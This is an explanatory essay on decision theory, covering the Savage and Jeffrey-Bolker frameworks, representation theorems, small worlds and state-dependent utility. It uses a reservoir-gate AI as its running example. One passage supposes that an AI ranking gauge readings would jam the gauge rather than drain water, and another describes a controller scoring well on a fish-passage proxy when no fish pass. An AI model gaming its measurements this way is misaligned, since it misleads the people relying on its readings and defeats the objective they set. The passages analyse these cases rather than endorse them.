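# Choosing the outcome space for an AI objective: the Savage and Jeffrey-Bolker frameworks

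## Preferences, probabilities and the choice of an outcome space

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. On the standard view, what the agent should do depends on its beliefs about the world and its preferences among the ways the world could go, and the theory specifies how these must be related. People who build AI systems have to supply the preferences themselves, usually as an objective on which the system tries to score well. The set of things to which an objective assigns value at the most basic level is its *outcome space*.

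The two best-known frameworks differ in what an agent ranks. The statistician Leonard Savage set out one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks acts, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published the other in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its central theorem. Their agent ranks propositions, which can be true or false and include some about the agent itself. Both build on the same few ideas about preference and probability.

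### Preference orderings and expected utility

A *preference ordering* compares options two at a time. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A to B; if both hold, it is indifferent. These comparisons rank the options if they are *complete* (for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and *transitive* (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, it trades A for B, trades B for C, and then pays a little to get A back. It now has A again but less money, and the trades can be repeated. Completeness is harder to defend. The encyclopedia's example compares two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it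 seems odd to call someone irrational for having no view. Most decision theorists therefore ask only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other conditions. A designer who writes an objective as a single number can't leave such gaps, because any two numbers can be compared. The ranking is therefore complete even for outcomes that nobody thought to compare.

For example, an AI might control a sluice gate on a reservoir above farmland and have to set it before knowing whether the rain will be heavy or light. Opening the gate sends water down a relief channel past the fields. If the gate is closed, heavy rain makes the reservoir spill over and flood the crops, but in light rain the fields stay dry and the farmers keep their irrigation water. Opening the gate gives a middling result either way. In heavy rain it spares the fields but damages the channel, and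 in light rain it wastes water that the crops will need. The kinds of rain are the states, opening and closing the gate are the acts, and each combination of state and act has a value.

| | Heavy rain | Light rain |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 6 | 4 |
| Close the gate | 0 | 10 |

Neither act is better in both kinds of weather, so the choice depends on how likely heavy rain is. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it arises. If heavy rain has probability p, opening has expected utility 6p + 4(1 − p) and closing has 10(1 − p). Closing is better at p = 0.3, by 7 to 4.6, and opening is better at p = 0.7, by 5.4 to 3. The two acts tie at p = 0.5, where each has expected utility 5.

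The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the 10 becomes a 20, the four results keep the same ranking, but at p = 0.6 the value of closing rises from 4 to 8 while opening stays at 5.2, so the AI shuts the gate instead of opening it. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive meaningful sizes from an agent's preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. If the flood is set at 0 and the best result at 10, an open gate in heavy rain gets a 6 if the agent is indifferent between that result for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best result and a 40% chance of the flood. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the agent's preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers.

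Unlike a lottery, the weather does not come with given probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather statistics for the region, she has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. The gate's AI has the same problem with its forecast, so a theory of real decisions has to account for the agent's own probabilities as well as its utilities.

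### What a representation theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a *representation theorem*. Theorems of this type show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Savage's and Bolker's theorems also derive probabilities from the preferences.

As the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out (Thoma, in *Decision Theory*), such a proof shows only that we *can* represent the agent as an expected utility maximiser, and other representations may also be possible. We need a further argument to connect the probabilities and utilities with what the agent believes and wants. Savage treated utilities as a convenient summary of preferences, while Jeffrey took them to be degrees of desire, which an agent has whether or not its preferences are coherent.

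A controller that stores the four values above and multiplies them by a forecast literally has utilities, but a trained network might make the same choices with nothing inside it that corresponds to those values. A commenter in *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion about AI safety, uses the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, to argue that a system can act as if it first worked out probabilities and then chose, without separate parts for the two jobs.

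Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies, or lives saved in different countries. They fitted a utility ranking for each model and each type of outcome, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if their entry won. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons. The experiment concerns the quality of written work under a hypothetical promise, so the rankings might still guide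 a model that picks actions directly. But it shows that we can't infer that a utility function drives what a model does just because the model's choices fit one.

The axioms can also fail. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. The answers had large, persistent inconsistencies, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. This need not conflict with the orderly rankings found by Zhou and Ackerman, who fitted pairwise choices that models made for themselves. But an objective built from answers like those Ford's group collected will have to override some of them.

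### Frameworks and decision rules

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) distinguishes two things that people call "decision theory". One is a framework for describing what an agent believes and prefers, and the other is a rule for choosing an act given that description. Savage's framework is usually paired with the rule "choose the act with the highest expected utility". In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent can follow either evidential or causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory weights an act's possible results by how likely they are *given* that the agent performs it, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about.

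In the gate example, suppose the AI's past record makes its choices evidence about the weather. Heavy rain has probability 0.8 given that the AI opens the gate, 0.2 given that it closes it, and 0.6 overall. The evidential rule, applied directly to those probabilities, gives 5.6 for opening and 8 for closing, so it favors closing. The causal rule uses 0.6 for both acts because the gate does not affect the rain. It gives 5.2 for opening and 4 for closing, so it favors opening. The values and beliefs are the same in both calculations. Deciding what an objective ranks therefore does not determine which rule to use, or the reverse, since either rule works with any values in the table.

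### What the gate's objective could rank

We have not yet said what the 6, the 4, the 0 and the 10 measure. The easiest outcomes for the AI to rank are the readings on its water gauge. But under that ranking, a gauge jammed at a safe mark is as good as a safe reservoir, so the AI has a reason to jam the gauge if that is easier than draining water. Ranking actual water levels removes that reason, but leaves the AI indifferent between flooding a wheat field and flooding waste ground if the reservoir level is the same. An AI that ranked harvests would distinguish between the two, but it would let the water into the village if that saved the wheat. Ranking outcomes by the residents' welfare would take the village into account too, but no instrument on the gate measures welfare, so the AI would have to infer it from things it can observe.

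In real water control, too, an objective can leave out the outcomes people care about. Ringkøbing Fjord, on the Danish west coast, lies behind a dam with 14 gates, which operators now open and close by hand. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the gates that was trained in simulation. Its first safety requirement is to keep the water between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference height, so that houses do not flood and nesting sites do not dry out. The gates should also let fish migrate, but no equipment there detects passing fish, so the coastal authority uses the time the gates are open as a proxy. A controller can do well on that measure even when no fish pass. In the dam task of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for machine learning, the score depends on meeting the daily demand for water, avoiding overflow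 and not releasing too much, but not on how the water affects crops.

No single one of these levels is the only correct place to define outcomes. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, observes that flooding in low-lying areas is a state of the world for someone buying a house, who can only take it into account, but a consequence for whoever sets environmental policy. He also describes a trade-off in how much to include. A model with too few features omits something the decision depends on, while one with too many requires more judgments and calculations than anyone can manage. A decision about whether to carry an umbrella should include the chance of rain, but not the chance of a dust storm on Mars.

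Ranking whole histories of the world, from beginning to end, is one way to avoid leaving anything out. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines how this affects the idea of consistent preferences, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, this is the money pump. If they are histories, the traveller may simply like histories that contain a round trip, and no sequence of choices could show that his preferences are inconsistent, because some utility function always ranks the history that actually happened highest. The same argument would make a gate that opened and shut all night, burning power, count as consistent. Ngo later came to doubt his exact definitions but stood by the general argument.

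Thoma describes the general form of the trick. Any cycle of preferences disappears if we split one of its members in two, say into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. That seems sensible, but it requires a judgment about which differences are worth caring about, which the axioms of preference do not supply. Someone has to make that judgment for the gate before anyone can call its behavior inconsistent.

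Histories are still hard to avoid. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether she succeeded. Similarly, if farmers want ten years without a flood, a dry field at the end of the decade does not show that there was none, since the field may have flooded earlier.

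The objective could also rank sentences, such as "the fields stay dry". This is closest to how people state what they want, but a sentence can be true in many ways. The fields stay dry if the AI manages the gate well, if there is a drought, or if the AI empties the reservoir in spring and leaves no water for the crops in July. How good it would be for the sentence to be true depends on how likely each of these is, and Jeffrey's framework values propositions in this way. In Savage's framework, by contrast, each outcome has to include every detail that affects how good it is.

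## Savage: acts as functions from states to outcomes

The table for the sluice gate has the form that Savage's framework uses, with a column for each state, a row for each act and an outcome in every cell. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) defines a *state* as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The agent neither knows nor controls which state is true. An *outcome*, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the agent, including effects on money, health, the well-being of others or anything else the agent cares about. An *act* is a function from states to outcomes, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act, even if they look different.

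In Savage's own example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet either way, but wastes an egg if it was good. The condition of the egg is the state, and the three ways of dealing with it are the acts.

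The cook may also not know whether one rotten egg spoils the whole omelet. Each state must then specify the answer to that question too, which makes four states instead of two. Savage thinks we can handle any doubt about what an act would lead to in this way, by adding distinctions between states. If the gate's AI is unsure whether the relief channel will hold, "heavy rain and the channel holds" and "heavy rain and the channel bursts" are separate states. Savage handles later decisions by treating a whole plan as a single act, such as "open the gate now, and close it at midnight if the rain has stopped."

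The value of an act f is its expected utility:

U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Here f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s, u(f(s)) is the utility of that outcome, P(s) is the probability of the state, and the sum is over all states. If the probability of heavy rain is 0.6, the formula gives 5.2 for opening the gate and 4 for closing it, as in the earlier causal calculation. The function u applies to outcomes, and U applies to acts. Value is assigned directly only to outcomes, so the set of outcomes is the outcome space. The 5.2 for opening the gate comes entirely from the utilities of two outcomes and the forecast.

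### The axioms

Savage derives both P and u from the agent's ranking of acts, which must obey axioms he labelled P1 to P7. The first six are enough for acts with finitely many possible outcomes.

P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. Savage admits that he could not refute someone who rejected it. But he reports that when he catches himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and has no trouble reversing one of the three preferences. He meant the axioms mainly as a way of checking one's own decisions for consistency, and thought them only a crude guide to how people behave.

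P2 is the *sure-thing principle*. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it without knowing. More exactly, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome doesn't change which act is better. Suppose two plans for the gate both waste water in light rain and differ only in heavy rain. If the AI prefers one plan, it must still prefer that plan after an engineer finds a way to avoid the waste under both.

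Savage also needs a way to rank outcomes, since the agent's preferences are all between acts. He uses *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second. P3, or *state neutrality*, requires this preference to hold within every event (any set of states), except events that the agent treats as virtually impossible, where it is indifferent between all acts. If a dry field is better than a flooded one, for example, it must be better in both heavy and light rain.

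Under P4, an agent that would rather bet on heavy rain than on light rain when the prize is a dollar must have the same preference when the prize is a penny or a car. P5 rules out an agent that is indifferent between all acts.

P6, a more technical axiom, requires that if the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that the agent would keep its preference even if one of the acts had a different outcome, however good or bad, in that one event. Coin tosses can provide the division. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and the AI may still prefer its chosen plan even if the village floods in one of them. If ten tosses are not enough, it can use more. P6 therefore implies that no outcome is infinitely bad. Savage observes that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend treats death as infinitely bad, though people sometimes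 speak of it that way. The axiom also implies that there are infinitely many states. The two-column table for the gate therefore cannot satisfy it, but a larger table can if its states include the results of coin tosses as well as the rain.

### From bets to probabilities

Suppose a man has two eggs, one brown and one white, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. Savage would offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If the man picks the brown egg, he thinks it at least as likely to be good as the white one. Savage preferred this to asking the man directly because he wanted to define belief through decisions and distrusted answers that came only from introspection.

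An agent considers event A at least as probable as event B if it would at least as soon stake a prize on A as on B. This definition needs P4, because without it the answer could change with the prize. P3 is just as important, because the method fails if the prize is worth more in one event than in the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition also leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes, though such a person could surely still think rain more likely than sunshine.

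Comparisons between events lead to numerical probabilities if there are enough events to compare. For example, an agent that considers a coin fair can compare heavy rain with sets of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. If it would rather bet on heavy rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on heavy rain, its probability for heavy rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's proof does not need a fair coin, because he shows that, given P6, the agent can divide the states into any number of nearly equal pieces. He counts how many pieces it takes to match an event, divides by the total, and proves that this ratio approaches a limit as the pieces get smaller.

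Once the states have probabilities, an act with finitely many outcomes is a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives the utilities. By Savage's theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability P and a utility u such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when U(f) is greater than U(g). P is unique, and so is u, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. If we double the gate's utilities and add 3, they become 15, 11, 3 and 23, and the expected utilities become 13.4 for opening and 11 for closing, so the AI still opens the gate. Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's framework allows a wider range of probabilities and utilities for the same preferences.

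Acts with infinitely many outcomes require P7, a stronger form of the sure-thing principle. Savage originally thought it reasonable to suppose that utility has an upper and a lower limit, but he chose not to assume it. In the revised edition of his book, he reports that he and Peter Fishburn had since found that the seven axioms already imply these limits. An objective that grows without limit, such as one proportional to the total harvest of all future years, therefore does not fit the full theory.

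### Why detailed outcomes lead to impossible acts

State neutrality is plausible only if one describes outcomes in the right way. Savage imagines a person who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If the outcomes are owning a suit and owning a racket, her preference between them depends on the state and P3 fails. Savage replies that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a brand-new racket while one's friends swim.

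The gate needs the same treatment. A full reservoir is good before a drought and bad before a storm, so Savage's outcomes need more detail than "the reservoir is full." A better outcome is "the reservoir is full and a dry month follows."

The proof also requires the agent to rank *every* function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Broome calls this the *rectangular field assumption*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the conflict between it and state neutrality as a tension within Savage's own framework. To see the problem, suppose the gate's designer describes its four results in full:

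- heavy rain damages the channel but spares the fields
- light rain runs to waste down the channel
- heavy rain floods the crops
- light rain leaves the fields dry and the reservoir full

A function can assign any of the four outcomes to each of the two states, so there are 16 functions. But only two of the outcomes can happen in heavy rain and only two in light rain, so only four of the functions make sense. These are opening the gate in both states, closing it in both, opening it only in heavy rain, and opening it only in light rain. One of the other 12, for example, assigns the outcome in which heavy rain floods the crops to the light-rain state.

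More detail makes this much worse. If the designer distinguishes ten levels of rain, with two possible outcomes at each level, there are 20 outcomes and 20¹⁰ functions, of which 2¹⁰, or one in ten billion, make sense.

These impossible acts include every constant act, because a constant act would need the same weather report to be true in every kind of weather. Yet Savage uses constant acts to define preference between outcomes. His bets have the same problem. To compare a bet on heavy rain with a bet on light rain, the same prize must be available in either weather, which is impossible if the description of the prize includes the weather.

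The sure-thing principle (P2) gives another reason to describe outcomes in detail. In a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, one option pays $2,400 whichever of 100 lottery tickets is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the certain $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the option with a chance of $2,500. P2 forbids this switch, because the only change is to a payment that both options share. A common defence is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing. If so, these are different outcomes and the choices don't violate P2. But the theorem then requires people to rank acts that lead to "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" even when they were never offered a certain payment.

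Some acts involve no contradiction but still could not happen. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a gamble in which the weather will be fine tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot control the weather, so a person who ranks this gamble has to imagine a world where cause and effect work differently. To use Savage's method to measure how bad a flood is, the gate's AI would also have to consider acts under which the crops flood if a coin lands heads, whatever the gate does.

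Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, argues that having to rank nonsensical acts is not such an important problem. Dreier asks whether decision theory can serve as an account of practical rationality, and starts from the point that the theory has no agreed interpretation. Ranking such acts is easy for a machine. If its designer has written down P and u, the formula gives all 16 functions an expected utility, including the 12 that make no sense, and the AI will never be able to choose one of those 12. The difficulty is greater for someone who wants to use the theorem in the other direction, to infer P and u from a person's preferences. A resident asked to rank an act that leads to a heavy-rain flood in light rain has little to go on except her views about how likely rain is and how bad floods are, which the ranking was meant to reveal.

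Another response is to change the theorem. The economist Peter Hammond derives expected utility from a form of state independence that applies even when different states have different sets of possible outcomes, so his version doesn't require acts that pair light rain with a flood caused by heavy rain. Unlike Savage's theorem, it relies on lotteries with known probabilities.

P2 is a reasonable requirement only when the acts don't change the probabilities of the states, which limits the choice of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her possible lifespans are unsuitable as states because smoking shortens life. The states would have to be something like the ways her body might react to smoke. Similarly, "the reservoir spills over" can't be a state for the gate, since opening the gate makes it less likely. The designer therefore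 needs some beliefs about what depends on the gate before drawing up the table, even though the theorem is supposed to derive beliefs from that table. The table also can't include a probability that the AI will open the gate, because acts are functions and only sets of states have probabilities.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage knew that complete descriptions were out of reach. If his theory were taken to its limit, a person would make only one decision, choosing a policy for their whole life that covers everything that might happen. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", since people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. In practice they deal with a *small world*, which ignores some of the distinctions between states of the *grand world*. If the grand world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, it has 4,096 states. A small world that concerns only the one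 brown egg has two states, and each corresponds to 2,048 states of the grand world. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

Outcomes also become coarser in a small world. In another of Savage's examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain results, although how good each one is for Jones depends on things he doesn't yet know. The convertible is fragile, and it will be worth having only if he gets the long vacation in a warm place that he hopes for. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the cash, and he would be glad to own one if prices rose sharply. Each of the three results is therefore a gamble, and in Savage's formal account, an outcome in a small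 world is an act in the grand world.

Broome applies this to the refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had offered as a proper outcome. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Broome considers this a strong objection to any sharp line between outcomes and uncertain prospects, though not conclusive, because complete possible worlds might count as outcomes with no uncertainty.

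Flooded crops, to which the gate's designer assigned a utility of 0, are an outcome of the same kind as the swim. How bad the flood is depends on whether the farmers can replant in time, whether their insurer pays and what happens to the price of bread. The designer had to guess at all of these to choose the 0. If the insurer goes bankrupt, a flood becomes worse and the number is out of date, although nobody's values have changed. Utilities in a practical model therefore reflect beliefs as well as values, and new information can be a reason to revise the utilities.

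The probabilities can go wrong as well. Savage asked when a small world would give the same probabilities as the grand world from which someone had carved it, and he found that it could satisfy all his axioms and still give different ones. He called a small world that satisfies the axioms a *pseudo-microcosm*, and reserved *microcosm* for one that also has the right probabilities. In a pseudo-microcosm, the probability Q(B) that we would infer for an event B is

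Q(B) = P(B) × D(B) / D

where P(B) is the grand-world probability, D is the expected difference in value between a better and a worse small-world outcome, and D(B) is the same expected difference given that B happens. If the difference is the same whether or not B happens, Q(B) equals P(B). Otherwise the small world makes B look more or less probable than the agent really thinks it is.

Suppose the only outcomes in a model of the gate are "harvest saved" and "harvest lost". Heavy rain ruins crops across the region and makes grain scarce, so saving the local harvest is worth 2 units in heavy rain and 1 unit in light rain. A human operator gives heavy rain a probability of 0.6. The expected difference between a saved and a lost harvest is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so Q is 0.6 × 2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Someone who studied the operator's choices with this model would find them consistent and conclude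 that he thought heavy rain was 75% likely.

Savage thought such a world was unlikely to mislead anyone, but he admitted that he could not find a practical test for it and that this was "ground for caution". He was confident only about cases like a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The number on a ticket doesn't affect how much a car or a thousand dollars is worth to an ordinary person. But rain affects the value of grain, and in most decisions that matter to people, the uncertain events also affect what the results are worth.

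### Probabilities depend on what counts as constant

*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows how general this problem is. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only after we decide which outcomes have the same value in every state. If we treat different outcomes as constant in value, the same preferences lead to a different probability.

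In a simple example, an agent chooses between bets whose payments depend on which of two states is true, and the amounts are small enough that twice as much money is twice as good. The agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in state 1 and a dollar in state 2. If a dollar has the same value in both states, the agent must think the states equally probable. But a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 150 yen in state 2, so the agent is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in state 1 and 150 yen in state 2. If a yen has the same value in both states instead, then 100 × P(state 1) = 150 × P(state 2), so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

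| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 150 |
| Probability if dollars have constant value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability if yen have constant value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both descriptions rank all acts the same way. An act that pays a dollars in state 1 and b dollars in state 2 has expected value 0.5a + 0.5b in dollars. In yen, its expected value is 0.6 × 100a + 0.4 × 150b = 60a + 60b, which is 120 times as much for every act, so the ranking does not change. State neutrality gives no reason to choose one currency over the other, because it requires only that more money be better than less in each state, which is true of both.

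We can do the same with any positive weights. We multiply the probability of each state by its weight, divide the utility of each outcome in that state by the same weight, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The weights cancel in the expected utility formula, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Preferences between acts therefore determine only the product of probability and utility in each state. We separate the two by assuming that certain outcomes have the same utility in every state.

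Baccelli (2017) discusses state-dependent utility as a problem for the practice of identifying beliefs from bets. We could ask the agent in the currency case how likely it thinks state 1 is, or what it would choose if it thought the two states equally likely. We might learn from its answers whether 0.5 or 0.6 is right. But these questions go beyond actual choices, the evidence Savage wanted to rely on.

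A designer who chooses an outcome space also chooses what counts as constant. If the gate's objective is in tonnes of grain, a tonne has the same value in a year of plenty as in a famine. If it is in money, a euro has the same value in both, and a tonne is worth more in the famine if the price goes up. This choice can change which act the AI chooses. The change from dollars to yen left every choice as it was only because the probabilities changed too. A designer usually takes probabilities from somewhere else, such as a weather service, and these stay the same whatever the outcomes are. Suppose an AI has to choose between a dollar in state 1 and 90 cents in state 2, and a forecaster gives each state a probability of 0.5. With dollars as the outcomes, the expected values are 50 cents and 45 cents, and the AI chooses the dollar in state 1. With yen as the outcomes, they are 50 yen and 67.5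 yen, and it chooses the 90 cents in state 2.

The same mistake can arise when an AI learns by watching people. Suppose the gate's AI has learned from the human operator using the model with two outcomes, so it gives heavy rain a probability of 0.75 and the harvest a constant value. So far it makes the same choices he would. Then new satellite data arrive that would lead the operator to lower his probability of heavy rain from 0.6 to 0.4. The weather service also announces 0.4, and the designer enters this number into the AI. The AI now has to choose between a measure that saves the harvest only in heavy rain and one that saves it only in light rain. The operator values the harvest twice as much in heavy rain, so for him the heavy-rain measure is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the light-rain measure 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The AI prefers the light-rain measure, by 0.6 to 0.4, because it values the harvest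 the same in both states.

If the designer had instead let the AI update its own probability on the satellite data, the AI would still have agreed with the operator. Data that move a probability from 0.6 to 0.4 multiply the odds by 4/9. The AI's odds would therefore fall from 3 to 1 to 4 to 3, a probability of about 0.57, and it would still prefer the heavy-rain measure. A probability inferred from someone's choices is safe to use with the utilities inferred from the same choices, but replacing only one of the two can change what the AI does.

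Decision rules that don't use probabilities are also sensitive to the unit. In an example from a later paper by Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, decision a loses 0.5 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and decision b loses 1 in both. Someone who wants to minimize the worst possible loss chooses b. Suppose the losses are instead measured in a second currency, one unit of which is worth 0.5 units of the first in state 1 and 2 units in state 2. Decision a then loses 1 in both states, while b loses 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, so the same rule selects a. Similarly, if a designer tells the gate's AI to minimize the worst-case damage, its behavior could depend on whether the damage is counted in money or in grain.

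### Building states and outcomes from programs

Savage's theorem takes a set of states and a set of outcomes as given. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that real decisions rarely come with either. An investor thinks about whether to buy IBM shares if her broker recommends them, and an economist later translates this into functions from states to outcomes. The translation may not match how the investor sees her problem.

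In this theory, an agent ranks simple programs built from *tests*, which are statements that are true or false, and basic choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, and the agent can nest these instructions. The theorem is that if the agent's preferences between programs satisfy certain axioms, there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability, a utility, and a way to read each program as a function from states to outcomes, such that the agent prefers programs with higher expected utility. The states and outcomes are derived from the preferences, just as the probabilities and utilities are.

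The gate example shows one advantage of this approach. If "heavy rain" is the only test and the basic choices are opening and closing the gate, there are four programs that behave differently: open, close, "if heavy rain then open else close" and "if heavy rain then close else open". They correspond to the four functions out of 16 that made sense. No program pairs light rain with a heavy-rain flood, because a program can only combine things that the gate can do. An AI may not be able to carry out all four, since it might have to set the gate before the rain starts, but it can compare them without imagining anything contradictory.

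In place of the sure-thing principle, Blume and colleagues use an axiom called *cancellation*. Its basic form covers two lists of the same choices in different orders, and rules out preferring every choice in one list to the choice in the same position in the other. They prove that this is equivalent to transitivity plus the trivial condition that every choice is at least as good as itself. A stronger form applies when the choices are functions, and requires only that the two lists contain the same outcomes in each state. For example, one list might contain "dry in all weather" and "flooded in all weather", and the other "dry only in heavy rain" and "dry only in light rain". In each kind of weather, both lists contain one dry and one flooded result. An agent that prefers "dry in all weather" to "dry only in heavy rain" must therefore like "dry only in light rain" at least as much as "flooded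 in all weather". This stronger form implies the central part of the sure-thing principle.

They do not require complete preferences, because they think it unreasonable to expect a person to be able to compare every pair of programs, however complicated. When preferences are incomplete, a state may have to specify more than which tests are true.

The approach can also make sense of choices that look irrational. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation as a treatment for lung cancer. One group was told how many patients out of 100 would be alive just after treatment, after one year and after five years. Another group was told how many would have died by each point. Only 18% chose radiation when given the survival figures, compared with 44% when given the deaths. In Savage's framework the two descriptions refer to the same event, so anyone whose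 choice depended on the wording would be inconsistent. For Blume and colleagues, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests. If an agent has not noticed that they are equivalent, her states can include some in which one is true and the other false, and her choices may then fit expected utility. An agent who recognizes the equivalence adds it to her *theory*, the set of tests she takes to be true in every state, and will make the same choice in both cases.

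A designer who asks residents what they want from the gate faces the same issue. To an engineer, "nine fields in ten stay dry" and "one field in ten floods" describe the same result, but residents may answer differently about them. Treating the two descriptions as one outcome in the objective overrides some of those answers, while treating them as two may lead the AI to spend effort bringing about the one that sounds better.

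This flexibility makes it easy for an agent to count as rational. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski for decisions with finitely many states and outcomes. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and monotonic, they always fit expected utility on some other set of states. Ngo's traveller, who could always turn out to like histories with round trips in them, is an informal example. An expected utility model therefore has little content until someone specifies what its states and outcomes mean.

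The construction also does not lead to a single outcome space. Many sets of states and outcomes fit the same preferences between programs, and Blume and colleagues regard this as a reason to look for features that all these sets share. Suppose the gate's operator always prefers the program "if the gauge reads above two metres then open else close". The outcomes behind this preference could be gauge readings, water levels or dry fields. If the gauge is the only test in the programs he ranks, his ranking does not distinguish a safe reservoir from a jammed gauge. To find out which he cares about, the designer would have to add a test for whether the gauge is working and ask him again.

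## Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences over propositions

In the programs that Blume and colleagues study, the statement "the gauge reads above two metres" can determine which act the agent performs, but the agent ranks only the programs. In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent ranks such statements directly. Joyce (2000) explains in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that an agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. A farmer who lives below the reservoir would rather learn that the rain will be light than that it will be heavy, although she can choose neither. Savage's framework cannot directly express this preference, because heavy rain is a state and his agents rank acts.

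In Jeffrey's *Frameworks for preference* (1974), the agent is part of nature, and its acts are among the facts that propositions describe. Jeffrey calls Savage's separate set of consequences "extraneous".

### One set of objects for belief and desire

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and we can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. "Not p" is the set of all the other worlds, "p and q" is the overlap of two sets, and "p or q" is the two sets combined. A collection of propositions closed under these operations is a *Boolean algebra*. It always includes a proposition true in every world, such as "it rains or it doesn't", and one true in none, such as "it rains and it doesn't". The agent gives a probability to every proposition in the algebra and ranks all of them except the impossible one, since nobody could learn that a contradiction is true.

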